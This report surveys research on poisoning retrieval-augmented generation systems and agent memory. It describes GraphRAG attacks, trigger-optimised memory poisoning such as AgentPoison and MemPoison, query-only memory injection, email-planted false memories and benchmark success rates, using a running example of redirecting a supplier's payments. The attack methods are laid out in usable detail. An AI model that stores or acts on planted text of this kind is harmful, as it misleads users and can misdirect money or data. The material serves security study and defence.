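Some systems turn the corpus into a graph before anyone asks a question. In GraphRAG, a language model reads the documents in chunks and extracts entities and the relationships between them, such as (Norrby Steel, banks with, Bank A). Software then groups closely connected entities into communities, and the model summarizes each community. For each question, the system retrieves the most relevant entities, relationships, summaries and original chunks.

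In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PoisonedRAG on this design with about 300 questions in each of four subject areas. Most of the questions require two steps, such as finding Norrby's bank and then that bank's payment code. They also tested GragPoison, an attack they designed for graphs. GPT-4o wrote the planted texts for both attacks.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
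|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88% | 58% | 89% |
| Geography | 72% | 59% | 76% |
| Medicine | 70% | 59% | 76% |
| Cyber security | 97% | 68% | 96% |

Building the graph weakens PoisonedRAG in two ways. First, the attack depends on the exact wording of the planted text, which GraphRAG replaces with its own descriptions of entities and relationships. The model may leave the false claim out of these descriptions, particularly if the same chunk contains the true one. Second, a claim that does get into the graph is usually attached to a new entity with one connection, and GraphRAG ranks relationships higher when they involve well-connected entities. *KEPo* (2026) likewise reports that conventional poison ends up in isolated, low-ranking parts of the graph.

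GragPoison attacks a relationship that several questions share. For example, planted text saying that Norrby Steel now banks with Bank B corrupts the answers to questions about both the payment code and the bank's opening hours. The attacker first uses a language model to infer which relationships the target questions depend on, then repeatedly picks the one that affects the most remaining questions until every question is covered. For each relationship picked, the attacker plants three versions of a false one and invents five supporting entities with links to it. These links raise its rank and its place in the community summaries. Each false relationship affected two to three questions on average, and the attack used 16% to 32% less planted text per question than PoisonedRAG.

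Liang and colleagues disguise each false relationship as an update, much as CorruptRAG does. The text gives a date after which the old fact no longer holds, and a reason for the change. In tests where the attacker knew the graph, leaving out the date lowered the ASR by 18 points on average, and leaving out the reason by 12. *KEPo*'s attack on graphs also invents a history in which one fact replaces another.

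The table counts any wrong answer as a success, so it may include mistakes the system would have made anyway. GragPoison reached 74% to 95% in a stricter test that counted only the attacker's chosen answer. PoisonedRAG's figures are identical under the two counts in all four subject areas. If both counts are right, the system never gave a wrong answer other than the attacker's on a targeted question, which seems unlikely for questions this hard.

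Other attacks change existing documents instead of adding new ones. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports an ASR above 93% for edits that target specific answers. A second attack in the paper breaks up the graph as a whole, and it lowered answer accuracy from 95% to 50% by modifying less than 0.05% of the corpus. An insider or a Wikipedia editor could make such edits, but someone who can only publish new pages could not.

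### How the attacks compare

The attacks differ in what they require as much as in how often they work.

| Attack | Planted documents | What the attacker knows | Aim | Best reported ASR | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG | One per question | The question and its true answer | A chosen false answer | 98% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
| AuthChain | One per question | The question | A chosen false answer | 90% | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models, DeepSeek V3 |
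| Phantom, hostile answers | One per trigger | Retriever's parameters, and the model's for some models | Hostility to a brand or person | 96% | Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters |
| Phantom, refusals | One per trigger | Retriever's parameters | Refusal | 100% (16% without attack) | The same four |
| BadRAG | Several per subject | Retriever's parameters | Refusal or negative answers | 75% for refusals | GPT-4 |
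| GragPoison | Several short texts per relationship | The questions; also the graph in the best run | Any wrong answer | 98% (97% without knowing the graph) | GPT-4o mini |

The ASR column can't be used to rank the attacks. Even CorruptRAG and AuthChain, which have the same aim, don't have directly comparable results. Both papers ran PoisonedRAG with one planted text against GPT-4o on MS-MARCO, with the same retriever and five passages, but one reports an ASR of 61% and the other 25%. The papers may differ in their questions, false answers or prompts, and whatever caused this 36-point gap could easily reverse the order of two attacks that are eight points apart. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by testing many attacks within one benchmark.

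### The subject of the corpus

A planted document competes for retrieval with whatever else the corpus contains on its subject. *Semantic Chameleon*, a preprint by the independent researcher Scott Thornton, compares a technical corpus (67,941 questions and answers from Stack Exchange's security forum) with a general one (96,561 Wikipedia articles). The attack plants one mostly harmless document that connects an ordinary subject to the attack, and another that contains harmful instructions, such as how to get around a login check. Thornton counts an overall success only if the retriever returns both documents for the target question and they stay hidden, meaning they turn up for fewer than 30% of harmless questions.

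By this count, one attack in nine succeeded on the security forum and none in nine on Wikipedia. Another 25 attempts on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles also failed, and Thornton concludes that the corpus acts as a defence. But in all 34 Wikipedia attempts, the retriever returned both planted documents for the target question. The attacks failed only because it also returned them for most of the harmless questions, probably because Wikipedia has little else on the subject. That matters only to an attacker who wants to avoid being noticed. On the forum, where the planted documents competed with thousands of real posts, both reached the prompt in only four of nine attempts.

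Thornton also tried three attacks on a corpus of 156,777 documents from a network security company. Documents he had optimised for other corpora never appeared in the results. After he optimised new ones with the company's embedding model, they ranked first or second in all three cases. He attributes the earlier failures partly to the company's distinctive vocabulary, but he had also used the wrong embedding model, so the test can't separate the two causes.

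### Adding keywords to the search

Many systems use hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching. In Thornton's version, a document d gets this score for a question q:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

Here v̂ is the similarity of the embeddings and b̂ is the BM25 keyword score, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The original attack optimises only v̂. When α was 1, so that keywords had no effect, the retriever put both planted documents in its top five in 19 of 50 attempts. When α was 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, it never did, because real posts that contained the question's words ranked above them.

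Thornton then redesigned the attack to optimise both scores. The preprint reports a success rate of 20% to 44% for this adaptive attack, compared with 38% for the original attack on embeddings alone. The 38% includes attacks that did not stay hidden, so the figures are not directly comparable, and a like-for-like comparison looks much worse for the defence.

| Search and attack | Both documents returned | Both returned and hidden |
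|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only, original attack | 38% | 6% |
| Hybrid, original attack | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid, adaptive attack | 100% | 20% to 44% |

By both measures, the adaptive attack did better against hybrid search than the original did against no defence. One reason may be that Thornton ran it on a sample of 2,000 posts, where the planted documents had far fewer competitors. He didn't run the adaptive attack against embeddings alone on the same sample, so his results don't show how much hybrid search hinders an informed attacker. The preprint recommends an α of 0.5 or less, but the adaptive attack succeeded 36% to 44% of the time at those settings and only 20% at 0.7. The preprint also gives two different figures, 62% and 48%, for how often the same 50 original attacks stayed hidden.

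Thornton did not test texts that start with a copy of the question, as those in PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG do. Hybrid search would probably do little to stop such texts, because they already contain all the question's keywords. Reranking is similarly limited against attacks optimised for the reranker.

### Other passages and the model's own knowledge

The other documents in the prompt affect whether a planted one changes the model's answer. Chang and colleagues tested this with 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents. They replaced the correct answers in genuine documents with false ones, then mixed the altered documents with unaltered ones. The false documents changed GPT-4o's answer 18% of the time when half the documents were correct, and 2.5% of the time when three quarters were. Adding an endorsement and a recent date to the false documents raised these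 rates to 55.5% and 46%.

Correct passages protect well against a plain falsehood but much less well against one that claims to be newer or more authoritative. CorruptRAG's results on Natural Questions follow the same pattern. A defence intended to bring more correct text into the prompt cut the ASR of single-text PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but it cut the ASR of CorruptRAG's first version only from 97% to 80%.

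AuthChain's method of covering every part of a question also works for true documents. Chang and colleagues rewrote true documents in this way and mixed them with false ones. When three quarters of the documents were false, the rewriting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80% to 88%. The staff who maintain the pump company's wiki could do the same with pages that answer common payment questions.

A model's own knowledge offers limited protection. When Liang and colleagues changed GraphRAG's prompt to let the model also use what it had learned in training, GragPoison's attack success rate fell by only one to six points. The dates in the planted texts may partly explain this, because a model has no basis for contradicting a claim that something changed after its training ended.

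Safety training can help when the planted content is openly harmful. Thornton compared answering models by placing the two attack documents directly in the prompt with five harmless ones. Measured by pattern matching, the attack succeeded slightly more often on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on GPT-5.3. But a second model that judged whether the replies were unsafe found one violation by Claude, five by GPT-5.3 and 14 by Llama 4. All 15 scenarios involved content that a model might recognise as dangerous, whereas a wrong account number for Norrby Steel would not look dangerous.

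## How does an attacker get text into an agent's long-term memory?

People write the documents in a corpus, but an agent usually writes its own memory, so an attacker who can't edit that memory has to get the agent to store the planted text. AgentPoison (2024) requires write access to the memory, but some attacks from 2026 require only an email in the victim's inbox.

### Writing directly to the store

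In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that look up stored examples before they act. In the simplest case, each record in memory pairs a past query with its solution. For a new query, the agent retrieves the records with the most similar queries and uses their solutions as examples. The attacker adds a few records that pair an ordinary query containing a trigger (a short string of words) with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent. When a later query contains the trigger, the agent should retrieve these records and copy the action.

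Phantom's attacker picked a natural word as the trigger and optimised the planted document. Here the attacker optimises the trigger x itself, using the parameters of the encoder E. The attacker takes a set Q of sample queries q_j, groups the embeddings of ordinary queries into N clusters with centres c_n, and searches for the x that minimises

$$L(x)=-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n}\sum_{j}\lVert E(q_j\oplus x)-c_n\rVert+\frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{j}\lVert E(q_j\oplus x)-\bar E(x)\rVert$$

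where Ē(x) is the average embedding of the sample queries with the trigger added, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term falls as these queries move away from all the ordinary clusters, and the second falls as they move closer together. A query about braking and one about changing lanes normally have different neighbours. With the trigger added, both land in the same region, which is empty except for the planted records, because their queries contain the trigger too. Queries without the trigger stay where they were, so the agent otherwise works normally. The search also rejects triggers that make the query unreadable or that make the model less likely to take the harmful action.

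Most of the benefit comes from the first term, which moves the queries away from the ordinary clusters. Without it, the retrieval rate fell from 80% to 57% for a driving agent on GPT-3.5 and from 66% to 26% for a question-answering agent.

Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among about 23,000 for the driving agent, four among 10,000 passages for the question-answering agent, and two among 700 for a health-record agent. The poison rates were about 0.09%, 0.04% and 0.3%, so the last is above the "< 0.1%" in the paper's abstract. The abstract also reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but only the retrieval rate was that high. In 81% of tests, every record the agent retrieved was planted. The average end-to-end attack success rate, which counts harmful results such as a collision, was 63% across GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

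Even the 63% may be slightly too high. On the health-record agent, a rival attack filled the whole prompt with planted records in only 9% of tests but still had an end-to-end attack success rate of 46%. Some of those successes may have come from prompts with both planted and genuine records, and others may be mistakes the agent would have made without the attack.

The attack assumes write access, which is already demanding, and also that the victim's query contains the trigger. An outsider has no obvious way to put the trigger there.

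### Asking ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. In its attack, MINJA, the attacker only needs to ask ordinary questions of an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker chooses a victim term, such as one patient's ID, and a target term, such as another patient's ID. The goal is for the agent to give the second patient's data to anyone who later asks about the first.

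These agents store each question with the reasoning that led to the answer. The attacker controls only the question, so the agent has to generate the false reasoning itself. Suppose the pump company's staff share one memory, and an insider wants Norrby Steel's payments to go to another supplier, Halden Metals. The insider asks for Norrby's account number and adds a few sentences claiming that Norrby's records are now in Halden's file. If the agent accepts the claim, its reasoning begins with a step that links Norrby to Halden, then continues as if the question had been about Halden. Dong and colleagues call this first step a bridging step. Without it, the record would jump from a question about Norrby to an answer about Halden, and nothing in it would lead the model to make the same switch next time.

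Another employee's question is unlikely to retrieve this first record, because the added sentences make the insider's question unlike a normal one. The insider asks again several times, removing another piece of the addition each time, which the paper calls progressive shortening. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples and copies the bridging step from them, even as the question explains it less. By the last round the addition is gone, so the memory now contains a normal question about Norrby with reasoning that leads to Halden. The agent will probably retrieve this record when a colleague asks something similar.

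Dong and colleagues tested health-record, shopping and question-answering agents on GPT-4, and the last two also on GPT-4o. For each pair of terms, they sent 10 or 15 attack questions, mixed in random order with 30 or 50 questions from ordinary users. The write rate averaged 98.2% and was above 95% in all six combinations of agent, model and dataset. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of later questions about the victim term that produced the false reasoning, averaged 76.8%. It ranged from 57% for patient IDs to 99% for shopping with GPT-4o, and was below 70% in three of the six.

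The write rate mostly measures how often the model accepted the false claim, because the memory stores filtered out very little. Two of the agents store every completed task. The shopping agent stores the tasks that its user, here the attacker, finds satisfactory.

### MINJA with genuine records in the memory

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the patient-ID attack on a health-record agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). When the memory started empty, the attack success rate was 62% with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When it started with six genuine records, two of them about the victim patient, the rates fell to 7% and 0%.

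Dong and colleagues had also tested MINJA with more genuine records, raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100. The ASR fell from 69% to 31% for patient IDs but stayed above 80% for medications and shopping. None of those ordinary questions mentioned the victim term. In the 2026 test, the planted records had to compete with genuine ones about the same patient, which probably explains why so few genuine records were enough to weaken the attack. A hospital's agent would have many genuine records for a patient under treatment, but perhaps none for one who had just arrived.

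The new test was also harder for the attacker in ways unrelated to realism. Sunil and colleagues sent two attack questions, where Dong and colleagues had sent 15. Sending four made little difference, which they attribute to the agent's retrieval method. The agent compared questions by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another), which favours any record with the right patient's ID. They used only one pair of patients. They also describe 50 versions of the attack, but no whole number of successes in 50 trials gives an ASR of exactly 6.67%, so the true number of trials was probably smaller. The study shows that relevant genuine records can defeat a weak version of MINJA, but not how well a persistent attacker would do.

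MINJA works across users only if they share a memory or the attacker takes over the victim's account. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shared memory in Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that serves everyone in a channel of the workplace chat service Slack and builds up one shared context. The paper also describes InjecMEM, a 2025 attack that, like MINJA, uses handwritten prompts to plant records through conversation.

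### Sending the agent an email

An agent that reads incoming mail can store text from a stranger who has never talked to it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes a version of this attack called GhostWriter. The attacker sends the user an email or calendar invitation containing a false claim, such as that a colleague has a new address. The agent processes the message and stores it in some form. When the user asks the agent to write to that colleague weeks later, the agent retrieves the claim and sends the message to the attacker.

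The attacker writes the text to resemble a request the user is likely to make anyway, so the attack needs no trigger. To do this without access to the agent, the attacker sorts a public collection of business emails by topic and finds the topic closest to the expected request. The attacker then rewrites the planted text until its average similarity to the emails on that topic is high enough. Torres and colleagues used a different embedding model for this than the one in the agents.

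They tested 16 scenarios, five times each, on five memory designs they adapted for office work, including Mem0 and A-MEM. Each memory already held a simulated week of emails and meetings. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The write rate averaged 98%, largely because most of these designs save every message. It fell below 100% only in Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the content before saving it.

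The retrieval rate averaged about 94% with the GPT and DeepSeek models, but was as low as 57% with Gemini and 65% with Llama. Gemini and Llama made less accurate memories from the emails, which therefore matched the later request less well. The use rate averaged about 60%. It was lowest in ExpeL, at 28% to 63%, because ExpeL stores records of past attempts and the model treats them more as examples than as facts. Since a planted email has to pass all three stages, the share that changed an action must be somewhat below 60%.

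Torres and colleagues also sent the agents a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo, a security benchmark. The agents stored it about as often as they stored GhostWriter's texts, but it changed their behaviour in a later session at most 17% of the time. It was not written to match a later request, so the agents seldom retrieved it.

The wording of the text affected what the attacker could achieve. Most of the reported results are for texts that state a false fact or make a polite request. These texts rarely got an agent to exceed its normal limits, for example by sending emails without the user's review, because the agents tended to treat a polite suggestion as optional. Blunt instructions got agents to exceed those limits more often.

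### Surviving a writer that keeps only selected facts

Many memory systems store only what a language model extracts from a conversation. Wang and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this step in A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem, another system that extracts facts. They filled each memory with 2,000 genuine entries and set up a personal, a medical and a financial agent. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASRs) across the three agents. An attack succeeds if the agent's answer follows the planted content. In plain RAG, the text goes into the store unchanged.

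| Attack | Plain RAG | A-MEM | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, adapted to work by chat | 43–72% | 6–31% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 11–26% | 1–3% | 3–14% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 89–90% | 77–83% | 91–95% |

AgentPoison's trigger has no connection in meaning to the harmful content beside it. The extracting model may therefore drop the trigger as noise, store the two as separate facts, or reword the trigger so that it no longer matches later queries. MINJA becomes less effective because the extraction breaks up its chain of reasoning. However, the comparison may understate MINJA's effectiveness, because Wang and colleagues normally planted one entry in a single message, and MINJA was designed to build up many records over several rounds.

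MemPoison deals with each of these problems. The attacker writes one sentence in which the harmful content depends on the trigger, so a model that separated the two would lose the sentence's meaning. At the pump company, the trigger could look like a warehouse name, and the sentence could give the account to use for that warehouse's orders. The trigger resembles a name because models tend to copy names exactly when they summarise. The attacker chooses the trigger's tokens using a second model that recognises names. The attacker also optimises the trigger so that texts containing it have embeddings close together and far from those of ordinary texts, much as in AgentPoison.

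The sentence joining the trigger to the harmful content matters most. For the personal agent with Mem0, the full method had an attack success rate of 95%. The rate fell to zero when the trigger and harmful content were put side by side without that sentence, and to 68% when the trigger didn't have to look like a name. Triggers of three tokens worked best, because the extracting model often reworded longer ones.

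Like AgentPoison, MemPoison has no effect until a query contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the trigger in a web page the user asks the agent to summarise, or use a phrase the user is likely to type as the trigger. They also describe planting the memory itself through a web page or email, but in their main experiments they plant it through chat.

The attack's success can depend heavily on which model decides what to store. Wang and colleagues tried the attack on Hermes, an open-source agent, with seven models. The planted text was a harmful medical recommendation presented as the user's preference. The write rate was 100% with four of the models, 83% with GPT-5.4 and 20% with Claude Opus 4.6, and the attack success rate with Claude was 12%. But in an earlier test, where a separate system wrote the memory and Claude only answered from it, the attack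 success rate was 88%. The researchers conclude that safety training helps more when a model chooses what to store than when it answers from what is already there. This is plausible, but Claude might also save fewer preferences of any kind, and they don't report how many harmless ones it saved. A model that rejects dangerous medical advice might also still store a false account number.

### Several harmless notes

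An attacker can also spread the false claim over several notes. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the attack of the same name, distinguishes three kinds of planted memory. The first is a single record that is openly harmful. The second is a set of records that each look harmless but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together. For example, one note might say that Norrby has two accounts, another might say that payments to the newer one clear faster, and a third might give that account's number. The third kind is a single record that has no effect until a particular occasion, such as the monthly financial report.

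The benchmark has 1,227 cases, in which the planted text arrives in a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another agent. Without a defence, agents using each of the ten models tested gave the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases. Larger models were no safer, with a rate of 64% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 67% for GPT-5.

*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) extends the second idea with EvoBreak, an attack on agents that learn from their own experience. The attacker gives the agent several tasks. Each task, and each experience the agent stores from it, looks harmless on its own.

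### Four ways in and six kinds of attack

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases, around four "write channels", the events that make an agent write to its memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a general instruction in its system prompt to save whatever seems useful. It may summarise a long session when the model's input is nearly full, which is called compaction. Finally, it may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, or skill.

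Their attacker can't talk to the agent and plants text only in the material it reads, such as files, emails and web pages. (In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues likewise plant the text in a tool result.) Dash and colleagues sort the attacks into six classes:

- *Explicit command insertion* tells the agent outright to remember something.
- *Conditional command insertion* does the same, but the command takes effect only when the user gives a common reply such as "yes".
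- *Salience-driven compaction poisoning* repeats a claim in different places or different words so that it seems important enough to include in the summary. The attacker can also make the text long enough to set off the compaction.
- *Policy-conformant fact injection* contains no command. It states a false fact of the kind that the system prompt tells the agent to save.
- *False precedent insertion* supplies an invented record of a task that went well, in the format of the agent's own records.
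- *Skill-procedure insertion* leads the agent through a task with a harmful step in it, which the agent then saves as part of a skill. If the agent refines its skills with use, each run that finishes without an error can entrench the step.

MPBench tests these attacks on Hermes and on OpenClaw, another personal agent, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The paper's "ASR" is the write rate. Its "retrieval success rate" is the share of successful writes that changed the agent's behaviour in a later session, so it combines the retrieval rate and the use rate. This appears in the table as the later effect.

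| Attack class | OpenClaw, write rate | OpenClaw, later effect | Hermes, write rate | Hermes, later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Conditional command | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False precedent | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Skill procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |
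| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

The two agents averaged a write rate of 50.46% and a later effect of 41.05%, but neither was close to both averages. The share of all attempts that changed later behaviour, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each class, averaged about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. For conditional commands, OpenClaw's write rate was 68%, but fewer than one attempt in ten had any later effect.

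Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent writes to and reads from its memory. Hermes has a looser rule than OpenClaw about what to save, and it begins compaction at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry doesn't have to match the user's request. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model decides to search it. The researchers conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison.

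The mechanism is convincing, but the evidence for it comes from comparing two agents that differ in several ways. Changing one setting at a time in Hermes would show how much each contributes. The rates may also differ in real use. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark placed the planted text directly in the prompt and told the agent to treat it as untrusted external data, a warning that many real systems don't give.

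## Does a planted memory change what the agent does later, and for how long?

An agent can store a planted memory and still never act on it. Suppose a stranger emails the pump company's assistant a false account number for Norrby Steel. The attack fails at the writing stage if the assistant's note about the email leaves out the number. It fails at retrieval if an employee later asks how to pay Norrby and the system fetches other notes. It fails at use if the false number reaches the prompt but the assistant copies the true one from the contract. Multiplying the success rates of the three stages gives the overall success rate only if researchers measure each stage on the cases that passed the previous one. They often measure the stages on different sets of memories, which makes the product only an estimate.

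### Getting six models to store a false memory

In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues reported tests of all three stages on six models. For the writing stage, they made 700 pairs of a document and a false memory about the user. Each document contained a request to save the false memory, and the user asked an ordinary question about the document. The documents came from 15 sources, including court cases, emails, news and program code. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances, such as a favourite brand or a large debt (behaviour goals). In the other 200, it was meant to make an agent do something harmful later, such as uploading finished files to the attacker's server (action goals).

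That request is worded as a template that works with any document and any false memory. The researchers used one model to propose versions and criticise the ones that failed when tried on a small model. They then used two Claude models to pick the best of 30 candidates. They used none of the six models under test in this process, so an attacker would not need access to the victim's model.

In the tests, either the answering model wrote to memory by calling a tool, or a separate manager did. The manager reads only the user's question and the model's reply, so it can store the false claim only if the claim appears in the reply. The table gives the write rates.

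| Model | Behaviour goals, tool | Behaviour goals, manager | Action goals, tool | Action goals, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

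(The paper's appendix gives 82.2% where its main table has 96.2% for DeepSeek, so one of the two is wrong.)

An attack that usually fails against a model may succeed when worded differently. In tests of an older attack, which puts the false claim in an invented customer review, GPT-5.4 with the tool stored only 3% of the behaviour goals, compared with 99.4% from the new template. DeepSeek stored 79% from the reviews.

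When Claude stored nothing, it often openly rejected the hidden request, in 42% of such cases for behaviour goals and 61% for action goals. The other models usually answered the question without mentioning the request, which leaves the user unaware that the document is hostile.

The manager results depend on which model is the manager. In a smaller test with 70 documents, five different managers received the same conversations, and the write rate across all six assistants ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The main results come from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the most permissive of the five, so a company with a stricter manager could expect lower rates than those in the table.

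The rates also depend on the software around the model. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, the researchers imitated each provider's product, including its instructions, memory tool and way of presenting uploaded documents. They reconstructed much of this from leaked prompts. For example, the GPT set-up inserts a document as plain text with no visible boundary, while the Claude set-up wraps it in labelled tags. GPT-5.5's write rate dropped when the researchers ran it in the Claude and Gemini set-ups, so its 99.8% rate partly reflects OpenAI's product design. Claude still stored few action goals in more permissive set-ups, which the researchers suggest may be due to its safety training.

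They also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live web products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in simulation, so the results show that simulated successes carry over to real products, but not how often a new attack would work on Claude. In the simulation, attacks on Claude had failed for about a third of the behaviour goals and nearly all the action goals.

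### Related and unrelated requests

Pulipaka and colleagues prepared a standard set of false memories for the later tests, because Claude would have been tested on very few action goals if they had included only memories that each model had agreed to store. They asked each model directly to save each memory and kept the model's own wording, or used another model's wording if it refused. They then ran 200 conversations about ordinary subjects and 200 agent tasks with files and tools. Half of the conversations and half of the tasks were related to the planted memory. For example, a question about kitchen equipment is related to a false preference for one brand of mixer.

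In the main test, a small language model chose which stored memories were relevant to each request. It retrieved the planted memory for 90% to 98% of related requests, but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

When the planted memory was in the prompt, it also influenced related conversations far more often (42% to 85%) than unrelated ones (0% to 6%). In agent tasks, agents used it for 60% to 89% of related requests and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. The conversation figures include cases where the influence was slight, but most were more serious. In 32 of the 42 conversations where the memory influenced GPT-5.4, it changed the substance of the answer.

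GPT-5.4 used the planted memory in 42% of related conversations, the lowest rate of any model tested, but in 83% of related agent tasks. Even the lowest rate in agent tasks, Claude's, was 60%.

The researchers think planted memories work best when they resemble useful background, such as a preference or a routine step in a job. This would explain the gap between related and unrelated requests. It also makes the problem hard to fix, because an assistant that ignored such background would have little reason to keep a memory. For example, if the pump company's assistant has a note about where Norrby wants its money sent, it should use that note when it handles a payment request.

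Memories intended to leak data were among the hardest to plant, but once they were in memory, agents used them at a higher rate than memories with any other kind of action goal. The rate for related and unrelated tasks combined ranged from 44% for Claude to 67% for Gemini. This fits what Wang and colleagues found with the Hermes agent, where Claude was much better at refusing to store a harmful memory than at ignoring one already there.

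The low retrieval rates for unrelated requests depend on a model that can reject irrelevant memories. The researchers also tested a retriever that compared embeddings and always returned the closest memories from a store of 40 to 60. It fetched the planted memory in 34% to 44% of unrelated conversations when it returned 15 memories, and in 3% to 6% when it returned five. For unrelated agent tasks, however, it fetched the planted memory at least 98% of the time in both cases. Requests to an agent and instructions planted for an agent use similar language, so even an unrelated pair can have similar embeddings. Other systems put every memory in the prompt, so they always include the planted one.

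### Multiplying the stages

For GPT-5.4 in related conversations, the separate tests give a write rate of 99.4% with the tool, a retrieval rate of 94% and a use rate of 42%. Multiplying these gives an estimated overall success rate of 39%. Pulipaka and colleagues also ran a coupled test on five of the models, in which only memories that the attack had planted went on to the next stage. In that test, 41% of attempts succeeded from start to finish, which is close to the estimate.

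The estimate is much less accurate for GPT-5.4 in related agent tasks. Multiplying 97%, 98% and 83% gives 79%, but the coupled result was 63%.

| Model | Related conversations, product | Related conversations, coupled | Related agent tasks, product | Related agent tasks, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 41% | 79% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 58% | 69% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 52% | 4% | 3% |
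| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 74% | 57% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67% | 69% | 63% | 66% |

The products in the table use the tool-based write rates, but the paper does not specify how the coupled test wrote memories. Its results mention an external memory manager, but that refers to the model that retrieves memories. For behaviour goals, the write rates in the coupled test are close to the tool-based ones. For action goals, GPT-5.4 stored 80% on average, which matches neither the 97% with the tool nor the 61.5% with the manager. Both tests appear to cover the same 200 action goals, so a different sample is unlikely to explain this. The researchers may have used another version of the planted text. The lower write rate accounts for most of the difference between 79% and 63%.

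Claude's gap in conversations has another cause. Its use rate was 69% in the separate test but 83% in the coupled one. The separate test included memories that Claude would have refused to store or that the retriever would not have picked. Memories that pass both stages probably look the most harmless and relevant, so a model is more likely to use them. Multiplying separately measured rates can therefore make an attack look weaker than it is.

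On unrelated requests, the coupled success rate was at most 1% in conversations and 5% in agent tasks. The paper estimates that the rate would reach 27.5% for Gemini in unrelated tasks if the system retrieved memories by embeddings. That is probably much too high, because it assumes Gemini would use the planted memory as often as it did in 12 cases where the retrieving model had already judged the memory relevant. When every memory was in the prompt, which exposes Gemini to the planted text just as often as embedding retrieval would, the overall rate was 7%.

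### One poisoned tool result, many later tasks

Each of those tests ended after a single later session. MemoryDojo, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, tests an agent for much longer. It has 155 trajectories, each a sequence of separate tasks that share one memory, and the longest has 60 tasks. In 93 of the trajectories, all the tasks belong to one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of ordinary conversations.

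The attacker adds text to one tool result, normally in the first task, and does nothing more. The attacker wants the agent to take a fixed action, such as transferring $10 to the attacker's account or recommending a particular hotel. The agent in the main tests ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with one of five memory systems: A-MEM, Mem0, Graphiti, Memora or Letta. Graphiti builds a graph of entities and relationships. Memora links short facts to the longer records they came from. Letta keeps a small core memory permanently in the prompt and a larger one that it searches.

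Yang and colleagues tested plain planted text and then text that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tuned for each memory system. Sol was given a description of the system and the attacker's aim, and revised the text over several rounds of practice tasks. After each round, it was given feedback on how many later tasks the text had affected and where the text had failed. The practice tasks used different tools from those in the benchmark. The table gives the results for single-domain trajectories, with plain text first and tuned text second.

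| Memory system | Write rate | Later tasks with planted text in the prompt | Use rate | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99%, 98% | 90%, 93% | 23%, 47% | 21%, 44% | 46%, 71% |
| Graphiti | 98%, 100% | 33%, 31% | 23%, 30% | 8%, 9% | 25%, 30% |
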